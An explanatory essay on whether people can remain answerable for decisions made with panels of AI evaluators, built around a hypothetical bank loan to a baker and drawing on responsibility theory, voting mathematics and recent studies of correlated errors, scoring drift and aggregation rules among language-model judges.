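# Whether People Can Stay Responsible for Judgments Made by AI Evaluators

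## What it takes to answer for a judgment

Institutions now make decisions about people using AI evaluators, which are AI systems that score, rank and check things such as loan applications, job candidates, scientific papers and legal claims. Often several evaluators contribute to a verdict, which a person then approves. If the verdict is wrong, somebody has to explain it, and the person who approved it may not be able to. One proposed remedy is to show that person which evaluators contributed, what criteria they used and where they disagreed. People discuss this remedy mostly in terms older than AI, which come from moral philosophy and from the study of public administration, where officials have long had to make decisions based on work they did not do themselves.

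In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. Four AI evaluators read the application, and each scores it out of 100. The credit history evaluator gives it 52, the business plan evaluator 55, the lending policy evaluator 48, and the cash flow evaluator 81. The bank's software averages the scores to get 59, which is below the pass mark of 60. A loan officer sees "Recommendation: refuse" and a button marked "Confirm". She clicks the button, and the bank sends the baker a refusal letter. The baker writes back to ask why.

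### Cause, answerability, accountability and liability

The officer caused the refusal in the sense that no letter would have gone out without her click. In the same sense, the analyst who set the pass mark at 60 instead of 58 also caused it, and so did whoever wrote the criteria. The political theorist Thompson (2017) starts from this "but for" test in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations. He warns that passing the test makes a person one cause among many, but does not make her the most important cause or morally responsible for the whole outcome.

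Thompson also addresses the excuse the officer might give that a colleague would have clicked if she had not. If this excused her, it would also excuse the colleague, and in the end everybody. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the outcome. Suppliers of evaluators have a different excuse, that their tool only advises. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) considers a hiring tool whose provider described it this way, and concludes that a provider whose tool supplies the information behind a decision keeps part of the responsibility for the outcome.

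On the standard view, as Thompson states it, a person is morally responsible for an outcome she helped to cause insofar as she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, and a manager who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may still have had a duty to know that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that someone else set their options. That does not remove their responsibility, but anyone who blames them has to say which alternatives were realistically open to them.

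*Answerability Without Answers* (2014) uses "answering for" something to mean giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. In *Deep Responsibility*, the philosopher Angela Smith writes that a person is responsible for a thing if it would make sense to ask her for her justifying reasons. Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. David Shoemaker finds three in ordinary moral practice, while Smith defends a single unified account against him in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). A working definition doesn't need to settle this disagreement. A person is answerable for a judgment when she is able and obliged to give her reasons for it and to revise it when those reasons fail.

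The part about revision matters because, as Jing (2026) points out in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, a philosophical paper on texts written with generative AI, responsiveness is a formality if objections can be collected but cannot change the conclusion. The part about reasons matters more for the baker. If the officer can say only that the system recommended refusal, she has explained how the letter came to be written but has not given a reason for refusing the loan.

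In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the party to whom the actor answers. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can include a fine, dismissal or public embarrassment, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not oblige any particular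 body to examine it.

Many writers treat answerability as a part of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes it the first of three steps, and Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, list it between responsibility and exposure to sanctions. In practice, one can still exist without the other. The bank may call the officer before a committee that can discipline her, and she may have no reasons to give it. Or she may have studied the file closely and have excellent reasons, but nobody at the bank has the standing to ask for them.

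Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or bear a penalty. It can arise where there is no moral fault, or none that anyone can locate. Thompson notes that a state can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers agree that organisations are moral agents. Moral responsibility can also exist without liability. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a costly meeting. Matthias observes that even if a legal system finds nobody liable, one can still ask who is morally responsible. So the bank might owe the baker damages although the officer did nothing wrong, and the officer might have been careless even though the refusal was lawful.

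### How an AI evaluator produces a score

Most of the evaluators discussed here are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. To turn one into an evaluator, an engineer writes a prompt. The prompt states the task, lists the criteria, describes the scale (for instance, what separates a 40 from a 70), includes the item to be scored, and asks for the answer in a fixed form, such as a number and a paragraph of reasons. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and ordinary software then extracts the number.

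The reasons therefore come out of the same process as the score. They may be a fair guide to what produced it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that. When the prompt asks for the number first, the model generates the reasons after the number is fixed. The paragraph is still useful to an officer because she can check it against the file, but it isn't a log of how the model produced the 48.

People enter the process earlier, when they set the criteria. The University of Notre Dame's *Can We Trust AI to Judge?* describes MetricMate, a tool that helps people write and refine the criteria a language model then applies. People also provide the scores against which the model is checked. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common procedure in which people grade a set of examples before seeing any machine scores, so that those scores don't influence theirs. Engineers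 then adjust the prompt until the model agrees with the graders often enough. According to the article, the graders work without support at a task people do badly, compressing a long response and a complicated rubric into a single number. Different graders also interpret the same rubric differently. An AI evaluator can therefore agree closely with human scores that nobody could give good reasons for.

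A panel is a group of evaluators whose verdicts on the same item are combined. An institution might use one to have different evaluators apply different criteria, as at the bank. Or it might have several models apply the same criteria, hoping that the others will outvote a mistake peculiar to one model. This depends on the models not making the same mistakes. Disagreement within the panel can also flag cases for a person to review.

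A panel needs an aggregation rule to turn several verdicts into one, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. A plain average of the baker's four scores is 59, so the bank refuses the loan. It also refuses under a majority vote, since three of the four scores fall below 60. If the bank counts cash flow double, the average becomes (52 + 55 + 48 + 2 × 81) ÷ 5 = 63.4, and the bank approves the loan. It would also approve the loan under a rule that refuses only when all four scores fall below 60. The evaluators' work is the same in every case, but the rules reflect different views about how much healthy cash flow should make up for a thin credit history. Somebody at the bank either chose one of those views or left a default setting in place.

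### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Thompson described it among government officials in the 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and named it one of four barriers to accountability that computers raise (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*).

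A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harmful outcome but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias introduced the term for machines that keep learning while in use, because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do and so lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

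A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Here the person absorbs the damage, which protects the technical system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

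### The argument for visible structure

The loan officer could fit any of these descriptions. She is one of many people involved, perhaps nobody at the bank could have foreseen the 48, and her name is on the letter. The proposal for improving her position is to give her a record of who judged, what criteria and weights they used, what reasons and dissent they gave, and how the verdicts were combined. This record can be called the visible structure of the verdict. The proposal can be set out as the following argument.

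1. The record gives the officer access to the grounds of the verdict.
2. Access to the grounds lets a competent person assess them.
3. If she assesses them, and has the power to change the verdict, then her approval is a judgment of her own.
4. A forum can question her about that judgment and check her reasons against the record.

If every step holds, a person answers for the refusal even though machines did most of the work. Similar arguments appear in research on explainable AI, which tries to make algorithms understandable. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports the philosopher Robbins's view that explainable systems would keep people in meaningful control, so that responsibility could be traced to designers and users. The paper accepts that explanations are necessary but raises the concern that those produced after the fact can lead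 the public to see a machine as an agent that deserves blame and to overlook the people behind it.

Most of the difficulty seems to lie in the third step. The first two steps only make it possible for the officer to assess the grounds, while the third requires her to have done so. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a judgment "unowned" when no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it, and argues that a trace of where a judgment came from cannot show that anybody adopted it. A complete record looks the same in the archive whether or not anyone has read it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt, gives some reason to expect unread records.

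The same step raises a second doubt, about the criteria. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published preprint, observes that a person can keep every power to intervene and still have authored nothing in the decision she accepts, because others chose the ends and standards by which the system judges. The officer might carefully check each score against the bank's criteria without ever having had a say in whether those criteria were right for a bakery. It seems she could still answer for the refusal, at least in part, since judges answer for rulings under statutes they did not write. But a judge can say why the statute applies, and the officer needs at least enough of the record to say why the bank's criteria apply.

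A record that could support all four steps would have to be fairly long. It would contain:

- the application as each evaluator received it, including anything left out or summarised;
- the model and version behind each evaluator, the full prompt, and the name of whoever wrote the criteria;
- each score with the reasons that came with it;
- each dissenting score, kept separate from the final result;
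- the aggregation rule, the weights and the pass mark, and who chose them;
- the limits within which the evaluators' scores are valid;
- what the officer looked at, what she changed and why;
- who can reopen the verdict, and how the baker can ask for that.

Dissent needs its own line because a final status can hide it. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), which concerns software that teachers build with AI agents, notes that a later checker can pass work that an earlier reviewer declined to approve. At the bank, the final status "refuse" hides a score of 81. The item on limits corresponds to what Jing calls an evaluation contract, meaning the materials, tasks, criteria, permitted inferences and failure conditions within which a judgment holds. An evaluator tested on loans to shops may be of little use to the bank in judging a loan to a farm. The entry for the officer's own changes follows *When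 AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), which recommends that institutions record where human judgment corrected the system.

Ye asks for somewhat less and proposes checkpoints. For selected decisions, such as the final recommendation in a peer review, someone must be able to give the reasons, stand by the result, answer objections and correct mistakes. These checkpoints can work without a record of every prompt and revision. Detailed records can also become a way to monitor employees.

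### The four conditions

Loi and Spielkamp describe a case that shows why a record is not enough for accountability. A public servant who handles hiring ranks applicants with a scoring program. Nobody has trained her properly, so she does not know that the program is unsuited to the post she is filling. Her managers encourage her to use it for everything, and she has little time to do otherwise. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully says that, as far as she can tell, the score is the fairest and most accurate method available to her. Loi and Spielkamp hold that no reasonable person should be satisfied with that answer, and also that blaming her would not amount to accountability.

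Her case and the argument above suggest four conditions a person must meet to answer for a verdict. They are the test for each of the seven cases that follow.

1. **Access.** She can see the grounds of the verdict as well as its result.
2. **Competence.** She knows enough about the subject, and about the evaluators, to tell a good ground from a bad one.
3. **Power and time.** She can change the verdict, and she has long enough to find out whether she should.
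4. **Someone to answer to.** A person or body is entitled to ask for her reasons, and something can follow if they are poor.

The first two conditions remove the excuse of ignorance and the third removes the excuse of compulsion, so together they match Thompson's account of when a person is responsible. The fourth condition is Bovens's forum. A record supplies access directly but helps with little else. Competence depends on training and varies with the reader because, as Loi and Spielkamp remark, whether something is explainable depends on the abilities of the person who receives the explanation. Time depends on how many files the bank assigns to the officer.

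These conditions can be met to different degrees. An officer with ten minutes for the bakery is better placed than one with forty seconds, but a careful reading of four evaluations might take an afternoon. The fourth condition can also be met by the wrong people. Loi and Spielkamp point out that a public employee refused promotion may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department, but not from the managers who imposed the software or the company that built it. Someone is then formally answerable, but the people who made the important choices are never asked to explain them.

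## Nine language models voting on the same question

Suppose the bank replaces its four specialised evaluators with nine language models from different companies, and gives each one the baker's whole file and the same criteria. The loan officer sees that all nine vote to refuse. That is more than a bare recommendation, but how strongly it supports refusing the loan depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

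### The case for voting

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose each voter is right more often than not on a question with two possible answers, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Then the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If nine independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, because it fails only when at least five of them are wrong on the same question. With three such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

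Judges are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If all nine judges always failed on the same questions, their majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where a panel of real models falls between these extremes.

### How the nine models performed

Kohli tested the models on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The questions came from three existing datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the model instead chooses between two hypotheses. For each question, 100 people had already given answers, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. Each test used 1,000 questions, with equal numbers of low, medium and high disagreement among people.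 The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Kohli also needed to know what nine independent judges of the same quality would have scored. Any group of judges tends to fail together on hard questions, so Kohli recorded how often each model confused one answer with another at each of three levels of difficulty. A simulation then used those rates to draw each of the nine votes separately.

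| Dataset | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Prediction for independent judges | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |

The majority's accuracy fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the level predicted for models that make independent mistakes. Shared difficulty explains little of this shortfall. On MNLI, it accounts for 6.8%, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three. The panel beat its average member, which was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI questions. The best single model matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two datasets, but an institution can't simply switch to that model, because it would need questions with known answers to identify it.

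All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of those 51, the models gave the same wrong answer. They voted unanimously on 319 questions, so about 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Dissent is therefore worth showing to the officer, but a rule that sends only split votes to a person would miss all 29 unanimous mistakes.

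Some of these mistakes are open to dispute. For 22 of the 51 questions, fewer than half of the 100 people chose the answer that counted as correct, and on average 35% chose the panel's answer. But the models also made similar mistakes on questions that at least 80% of people answered alike, and on RewardBench, a test with a definite answer key in which a model picks the better of two responses.

Kohli tried several ways of making the votes more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness to the models' output made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%. Keeping only the best model from each company didn't help either. The three pairs of models with the most similar mistakes all came from different companies, so an officer who sees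 seven company names beside the votes learns little about how diverse the panel is.

Better ways of counting the votes also failed to close the gap. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy and estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Another method, which gives less weight to models that fail together, closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. One would expect weighting to fall short, since it can't produce the right answer when all nine votes are wrong.

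### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. Each judge scores 1 for a mistake on a question and 0 otherwise, and r is the average correlation between two judges' scores. If r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always fail together. For simplicity, we assume that each judge's score has the same variance, σ². The formula then takes four steps.

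1. The scores of n judges add up to a total with variance nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². The first term comes from the judges separately, and the second from every pairing of one judge with another.
2. Dividing the total by n gives the average score, which has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.
3. The average score of m independent judges has variance σ²/m.
4. These two variances are equal when m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

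The result, m, is the effective number of votes. Kohli uses the same formula, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish, and sets r to the average over all 36 pairs of models.

On RewardBench, r was 0.44, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges that overlap to the same degree barely helps. A hundred would give 2.24 effective votes, and no number could give more than 1/r, or about 2.27. On the three inference datasets, r was between 0.33 and 0.39, and the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes. People's mistakes are also correlated, though apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

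The effective number of votes doesn't measure how often a panel is right. The panel had fewer effective votes on RewardBench than on MNLI, but it was right 92.7% of the time because its members were individually better at that task. The value of r is also specific to one panel doing one task. The models in this panel date from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli notes that later ones may overlap less. The bank would need past applications with known right answers to measure r for itself, and these would be hard to get because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

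### What agreement is worth

Models can also agree with each other about something other than what people care about. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For scores of how natural the language was, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models, 0.357 between two people, and only 0.207 between a model and a person. The pattern was similar for spotting made-up claims. For whether the answer did what the task asked, a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.418, compared with 0.474 between people.

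Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that averaging more models brings the result closer to the models' shared view, not to the human one. This matters for the bank because it uses both checkable and subjective criteria. If nine models agree on whether the baker missed a loan payment, they are probably right, because that can be checked. Their agreement on whether her business plan is convincing is weaker evidence, because that criterion is more subjective.

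An institution might respond by demanding unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this with panels of up to six models that checked database queries written by other models or by themselves. A panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, since each added member could veto a query. Results also varied a good deal among panels of the same size, depending on which models they contained. The test was small, with 82 tasks, and did not try majority voting. It does show that a strict rule partly exchanges one kind of mistake for another. If the bank approved loans only when all nine models agreed, it would make fewer bad loans but refuse more good applicants.

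### Evaluators that read different things

An evaluator that differs from the others might add more than another similar one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this happens. The theory describes each evaluator by a partition, which divides the things it might have to judge into groups whose members it can't tell apart. The evaluator must therefore give the same verdict to everything in a group.

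In Mahran's example, evaluators look at solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. An evaluator that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Giving it longer and more careful criteria doesn't change these groups if it still reads only the answer. Adding a second evaluator that reads only the answer doesn't change them either, even if a different company built it.

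A second evaluator, which reads only the reasoning, is cruder by itself because it sorts the 20 solutions into two groups, valid and flawed. But together the two evaluators can tell all 20 apart. Mahran proves that, in general, a new evaluator adds to what a panel can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of cases that the existing members all treat as the same.

This fits Kohli's finding but doesn't fully explain it. All nine models were given the same sentences and instructions, so they may well have missed the same differences. But Mahran's groups are exact, whereas real models sometimes detect a difference and sometimes miss it. Being able to tell two cases apart also doesn't guarantee judging either correctly, so a panel can share mistakes even when its members can detect every relevant difference.

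The bank's original panel was better designed in this respect than nine general judges would be. Its cash flow evaluator looked at something the others ignored, so its score of 81 reflected information that the other scores did not. If all four evaluators ran on the same model, they could still have misread the same figure in the file. The aggregation rule can also discard what a different evaluator contributes. If nine evaluators read only the final answer and one reads the reasoning, a majority vote will accept every solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, by nine votes to one. The officer would need the full record to notice the problem.

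### How much each vote contributed

Suppose the nine models have refused a loan by majority vote, and someone asks how far each vote was responsible. Under the "but for" test, a vote caused the refusal only if changing it would have reversed the result. If the vote was 5 to 4, each of the five votes to refuse passes the test. If it was 9 to 0, none does, because changing one vote still leaves a majority of 8 to 1, so the test oddly implies that no single vote caused a unanimous refusal.

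Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* solves this by giving each vote a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that vote became decisive. At 5 to 4, k is 0, so each majority vote has a degree of 1. At 7 to 2, two other votes would have to change, so the degree is 1/3. At 9 to 0, four would have to change, so it is 1/5. A vote against the winning side has a degree of 0.

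These figures have no fixed total. The five majority votes at 5 to 4 add up to 5, and the nine votes at 9 to 0 add up to 1.8. The figures also depend on what the analyst counts as a possible cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same theory, notes that only what the analyst includes as a variable can be a cause, and that people often disagree about causes because they include different variables. If all nine models refuse the baker because their training data contained the same false claim about bakeries, an analyst who includes only the votes will give each a degree of 1/5. If the analyst also includes the false claim, it gets a degree of 1, because removing it alone would have reversed the verdict. Responsibility seemed thinly spread over nine votes, but it can now be traced to the people who built the models, or to those who chose them without checking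 for shared mistakes.

The degree of responsibility is a causal measure of how close a vote came to deciding the outcome. It doesn't measure answerability. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the agent's alternatives, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

The bank's first panel shows how much the two ideas can differ. The four scores averaged 59, and adding four points to any one of them would have raised the average to the pass mark. Each score therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the refusal, including the cash flow score of 81, the only one in the baker's favour. It would make no sense to ask how that score justifies the refusal. By contrast, a member of a human loan committee that votes 9 to 0 to refuse a loan has a degree of only 1/5, but the other eight votes do not reduce her obligation to be able to give her reasons.

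Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, taking into account what the agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the rest have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as he knew, his shot had a one in ten chance of killing the prisoner. This comes closer to Thompson's point about negligent ignorance. If the bank has told its officer that nine votes are worth about two, she can't later defend herself by saying that the unanimous vote reassured her. But blame in this sense depends only on beliefs and outcomes, so a person can have a lot of it without having any reasons to give.

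### Strictness, new versions and re-running a verdict

When models give scores instead of choosing between fixed answers, they can also differ in how strictly they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as essay markers in a pre-registered audit, setting the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting data. The models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each essay at least three times.

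A model's severity is the average difference between its scores and the human ones. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model (Llama 3.3 70B) gave 30 points more than the human markers and the strictest (Claude Sonnet 4.6) gave 189 fewer, a range of 219 points. Correlation with human scores, a common check on AI evaluators, would miss this because taking 100 points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the most lenient and the strictest model were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

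Averaging over a panel removes such differences only if the strict and lenient models balance. Eleven of the 12 models were stricter than the human markers, so the average of all 12 would be about 88 points below the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest models. When Sunkavalli corrected the model's scores using 100 essays that people had marked, that figure fell to 10%, but another 16% then passed on the corrected score after failing on the human one. The human scores came from websites for practice essays, with no record of who the markers were, so the true standard is uncertain, though this doesn't affect the 219-point range between the models.

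Strictness also changed from one version of a model to the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same company, and the scores in every pair differed by more than chance would explain. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a 19-point drop between two versions of Claude Opus.

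These versions had different names, so the audit doesn't show that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Agreement with human markers moved in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that strictness would shift while agreement held steady. Had the prediction been right, anyone who monitored only agreement would have missed the change. Unannounced changes are still possible because some model names are aliases that a provider can redirect to a new model. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had the models re-mark the same 12 essays at three points during the study. The check revealed that the provider had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 before it could mark the English essays.

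The audit has limits as evidence. It is a preprint by a single author, who ran every model through one company's platform, and only the author's own records show that the registration came before the data. Rewording the English marking instructions also changed how the models ranked by strictness. But the shifts between versions are large, and they are directly relevant if the baker complains a year later and the bank runs her file again.

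If the bank's model has a newer version by then, a different score may reflect a change in the model's strictness and have nothing to do with the bakery. With a score of 59 and a pass mark of 60, a one-point increase would reverse the verdict. The bank could not correct for this by subtracting the average shift between versions, because individual essays in Sunkavalli's data varied around that average with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the bank cannot repeat the original evaluation.

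If the old model is still available and gives the same score, the bank learns that the model is consistent, but not whether the score was right. Sunkavalli found that most of the models gave fairly stable scores after a single reading, and that averaging more readings did not bring the scores closer to the human ones.

The bank can prepare for new versions by keeping a fixed set of applications and scoring them with both the old and new versions before the old one disappears. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. For the baker's complaint, the record from the day of the verdict is still the best evidence of how the bank reached it. A new run gives the officer a second opinion from what may be a different evaluator, and if it contradicts the first, she has to give her own reasons for choosing between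 them.

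## Verdicts broken down by criterion, with disagreements sent to a person

A single score or vote gives the loan officer little to examine. The bank could instead ask each evaluator for a verdict on every criterion, show her the results in a table, and send her only the applications on which the evaluators disagree. She would see where an application is weak and have more time for the difficult ones. But the bank would still have to decide how the criteria combine into a verdict and which disagreements she should review.

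### Voting on the criteria or on the result

Suppose the bank approves a loan only if the business plan is sound and the applicant can repay. Three evaluators assess the baker on both criteria.

| | Is the plan sound? | Can she repay? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

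A majority of the three evaluators accepts the baker's plan, and a majority accepts that she can repay, which together should be enough for approval. Yet two of the three would refuse the loan. The bank will therefore lend her the money for her oven if it counts votes on each criterion, but not if it counts votes on the final decision.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this puzzle in appeal courts, where a majority of judges can accept every element of a claim while a majority rejects the claim itself. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with recognising that the problem extends beyond courts and naming it the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) then proved that no rule can work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, settle every question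 in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. If the bank votes only on the criteria, it no longer settles the result by a vote on the result itself, and if it votes only on the result, it has no collective view of the criteria.

Voting on the criteria is also more lenient than voting on the result. An evaluator who approves a loan must have judged that the applicant meets both criteria, so any application that wins a majority on the result also wins one on each criterion. The reverse isn't true, as the baker's case shows. Suppose each evaluator is right about each criterion 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. An applicant who meets both criteria then gets the loan about 80% of the time if the bank votes on the criteria, and 70% if it votes on the result. For an applicant who meets only one criterion, the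 chances are about 9% and 7%.

The choice therefore affects how many good applicants the bank turns away to avoid bad loans. That is a question of lending policy, and the people responsible for it should settle it before they know which applicants it will help. If the officer could choose the procedure for each application, she could get either result for the baker. An engineer has no authority to decide the question by leaving a default setting in place.

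The record must also include the choice, because the same six verdicts on the criteria can support an approval or a refusal. Without it, the baker would learn that most of the evaluators accepted both her plan and her ability to repay, and the refusal letter would make no sense to her. The officer would struggle to explain it too, because she couldn't say that the panel found the plan weak or doubted that the baker could repay. A vote on the criteria at least gives the officer reasons that fit the result, which is an argument for using it when someone has to answer for the verdict.

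### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on the winner

In the baker's case, the evaluators disagree about the criteria themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that language models often agree about the qualities of two answers and still disagree about which is better. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked 21 models which answer in each pair was better. In separate prompts, the models compared the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Each model made every attribute comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the comparison counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

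When two of the 19 models in the main analysis picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. The main analysis excludes two other models because they tended to choose an answer by its position. Including them lowers the first figure to 83.6%. In one example, the 19 models split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

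A table of attribute scores for the workout plans would show almost complete agreement and leave the split unexplained. The models apparently differed over how much each quality matters. To measure such differences, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices:

P(model prefers answer A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer the model found stronger on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The constant b captures any general leaning towards A, and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights describe a pattern in the model's choices and may not match how it reaches them. When the researchers estimated a model's weights from separate halves of the data, the two sets closely matched, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave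 more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Weighting explains only part of the disagreement, because agreement on some important attributes was much lower than the 85.9% average. When models picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%, where chance would give 50%. Even when two models agreed on every attribute they had both judged consistently, with at least 20 such attributes, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases, compared with 26% across the whole collection. These cases may also have been easier to judge, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much disagreement comes from the attributes. Cao and colleagues call weighting "another source" of disagreement and don't claim it is the main one.

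An institution can weigh the attributes itself. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights from reference labels showing the preferred answer in each pair. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Naming the most important attributes in the prompt gave less control over the weights. With six attributes named, one small model agreed with the labels more often, but its estimated weights moved further from the target weights.

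If the bank applies its own weights in ordinary software, the officer can read them and ask who approved them. The bank still has to decide where to get the weights. Weights learned from past decisions will repeat the preferences of whoever made those decisions, and those preferences can vary a lot. In the JudgeProfile data, for example, longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

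### Trade-offs that the criteria leave open

If nobody sets the weights, the models have to settle conflicts between criteria in some other way. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call it "silent value completion" when a model picks a winner that the criteria don't determine and doesn't state the extra assumption needed to justify the choice. The term describes the verdict and implies nothing about the model's intentions.

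One can check whether the criteria determine a verdict by working out the lowest and highest results that any weighting allowed by the institution could produce. Suppose the bank's policy lets each of the baker's four original scores count for 20% to 40% of the total.

- The lowest total puts 40% on lending policy: 0.4 × 48 + 0.2 × (52 + 55 + 81) = 56.8.
- The highest total puts 40% on cash flow, which is the same as counting it double, and again comes to 63.4.

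The pass mark of 60 lies between them, so the policy supports neither an approval nor a refusal. The average of 59 decided the case only because the software weighted the criteria equally. Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of answers, where one answer is a supported winner only if every allowed weighting favours it.

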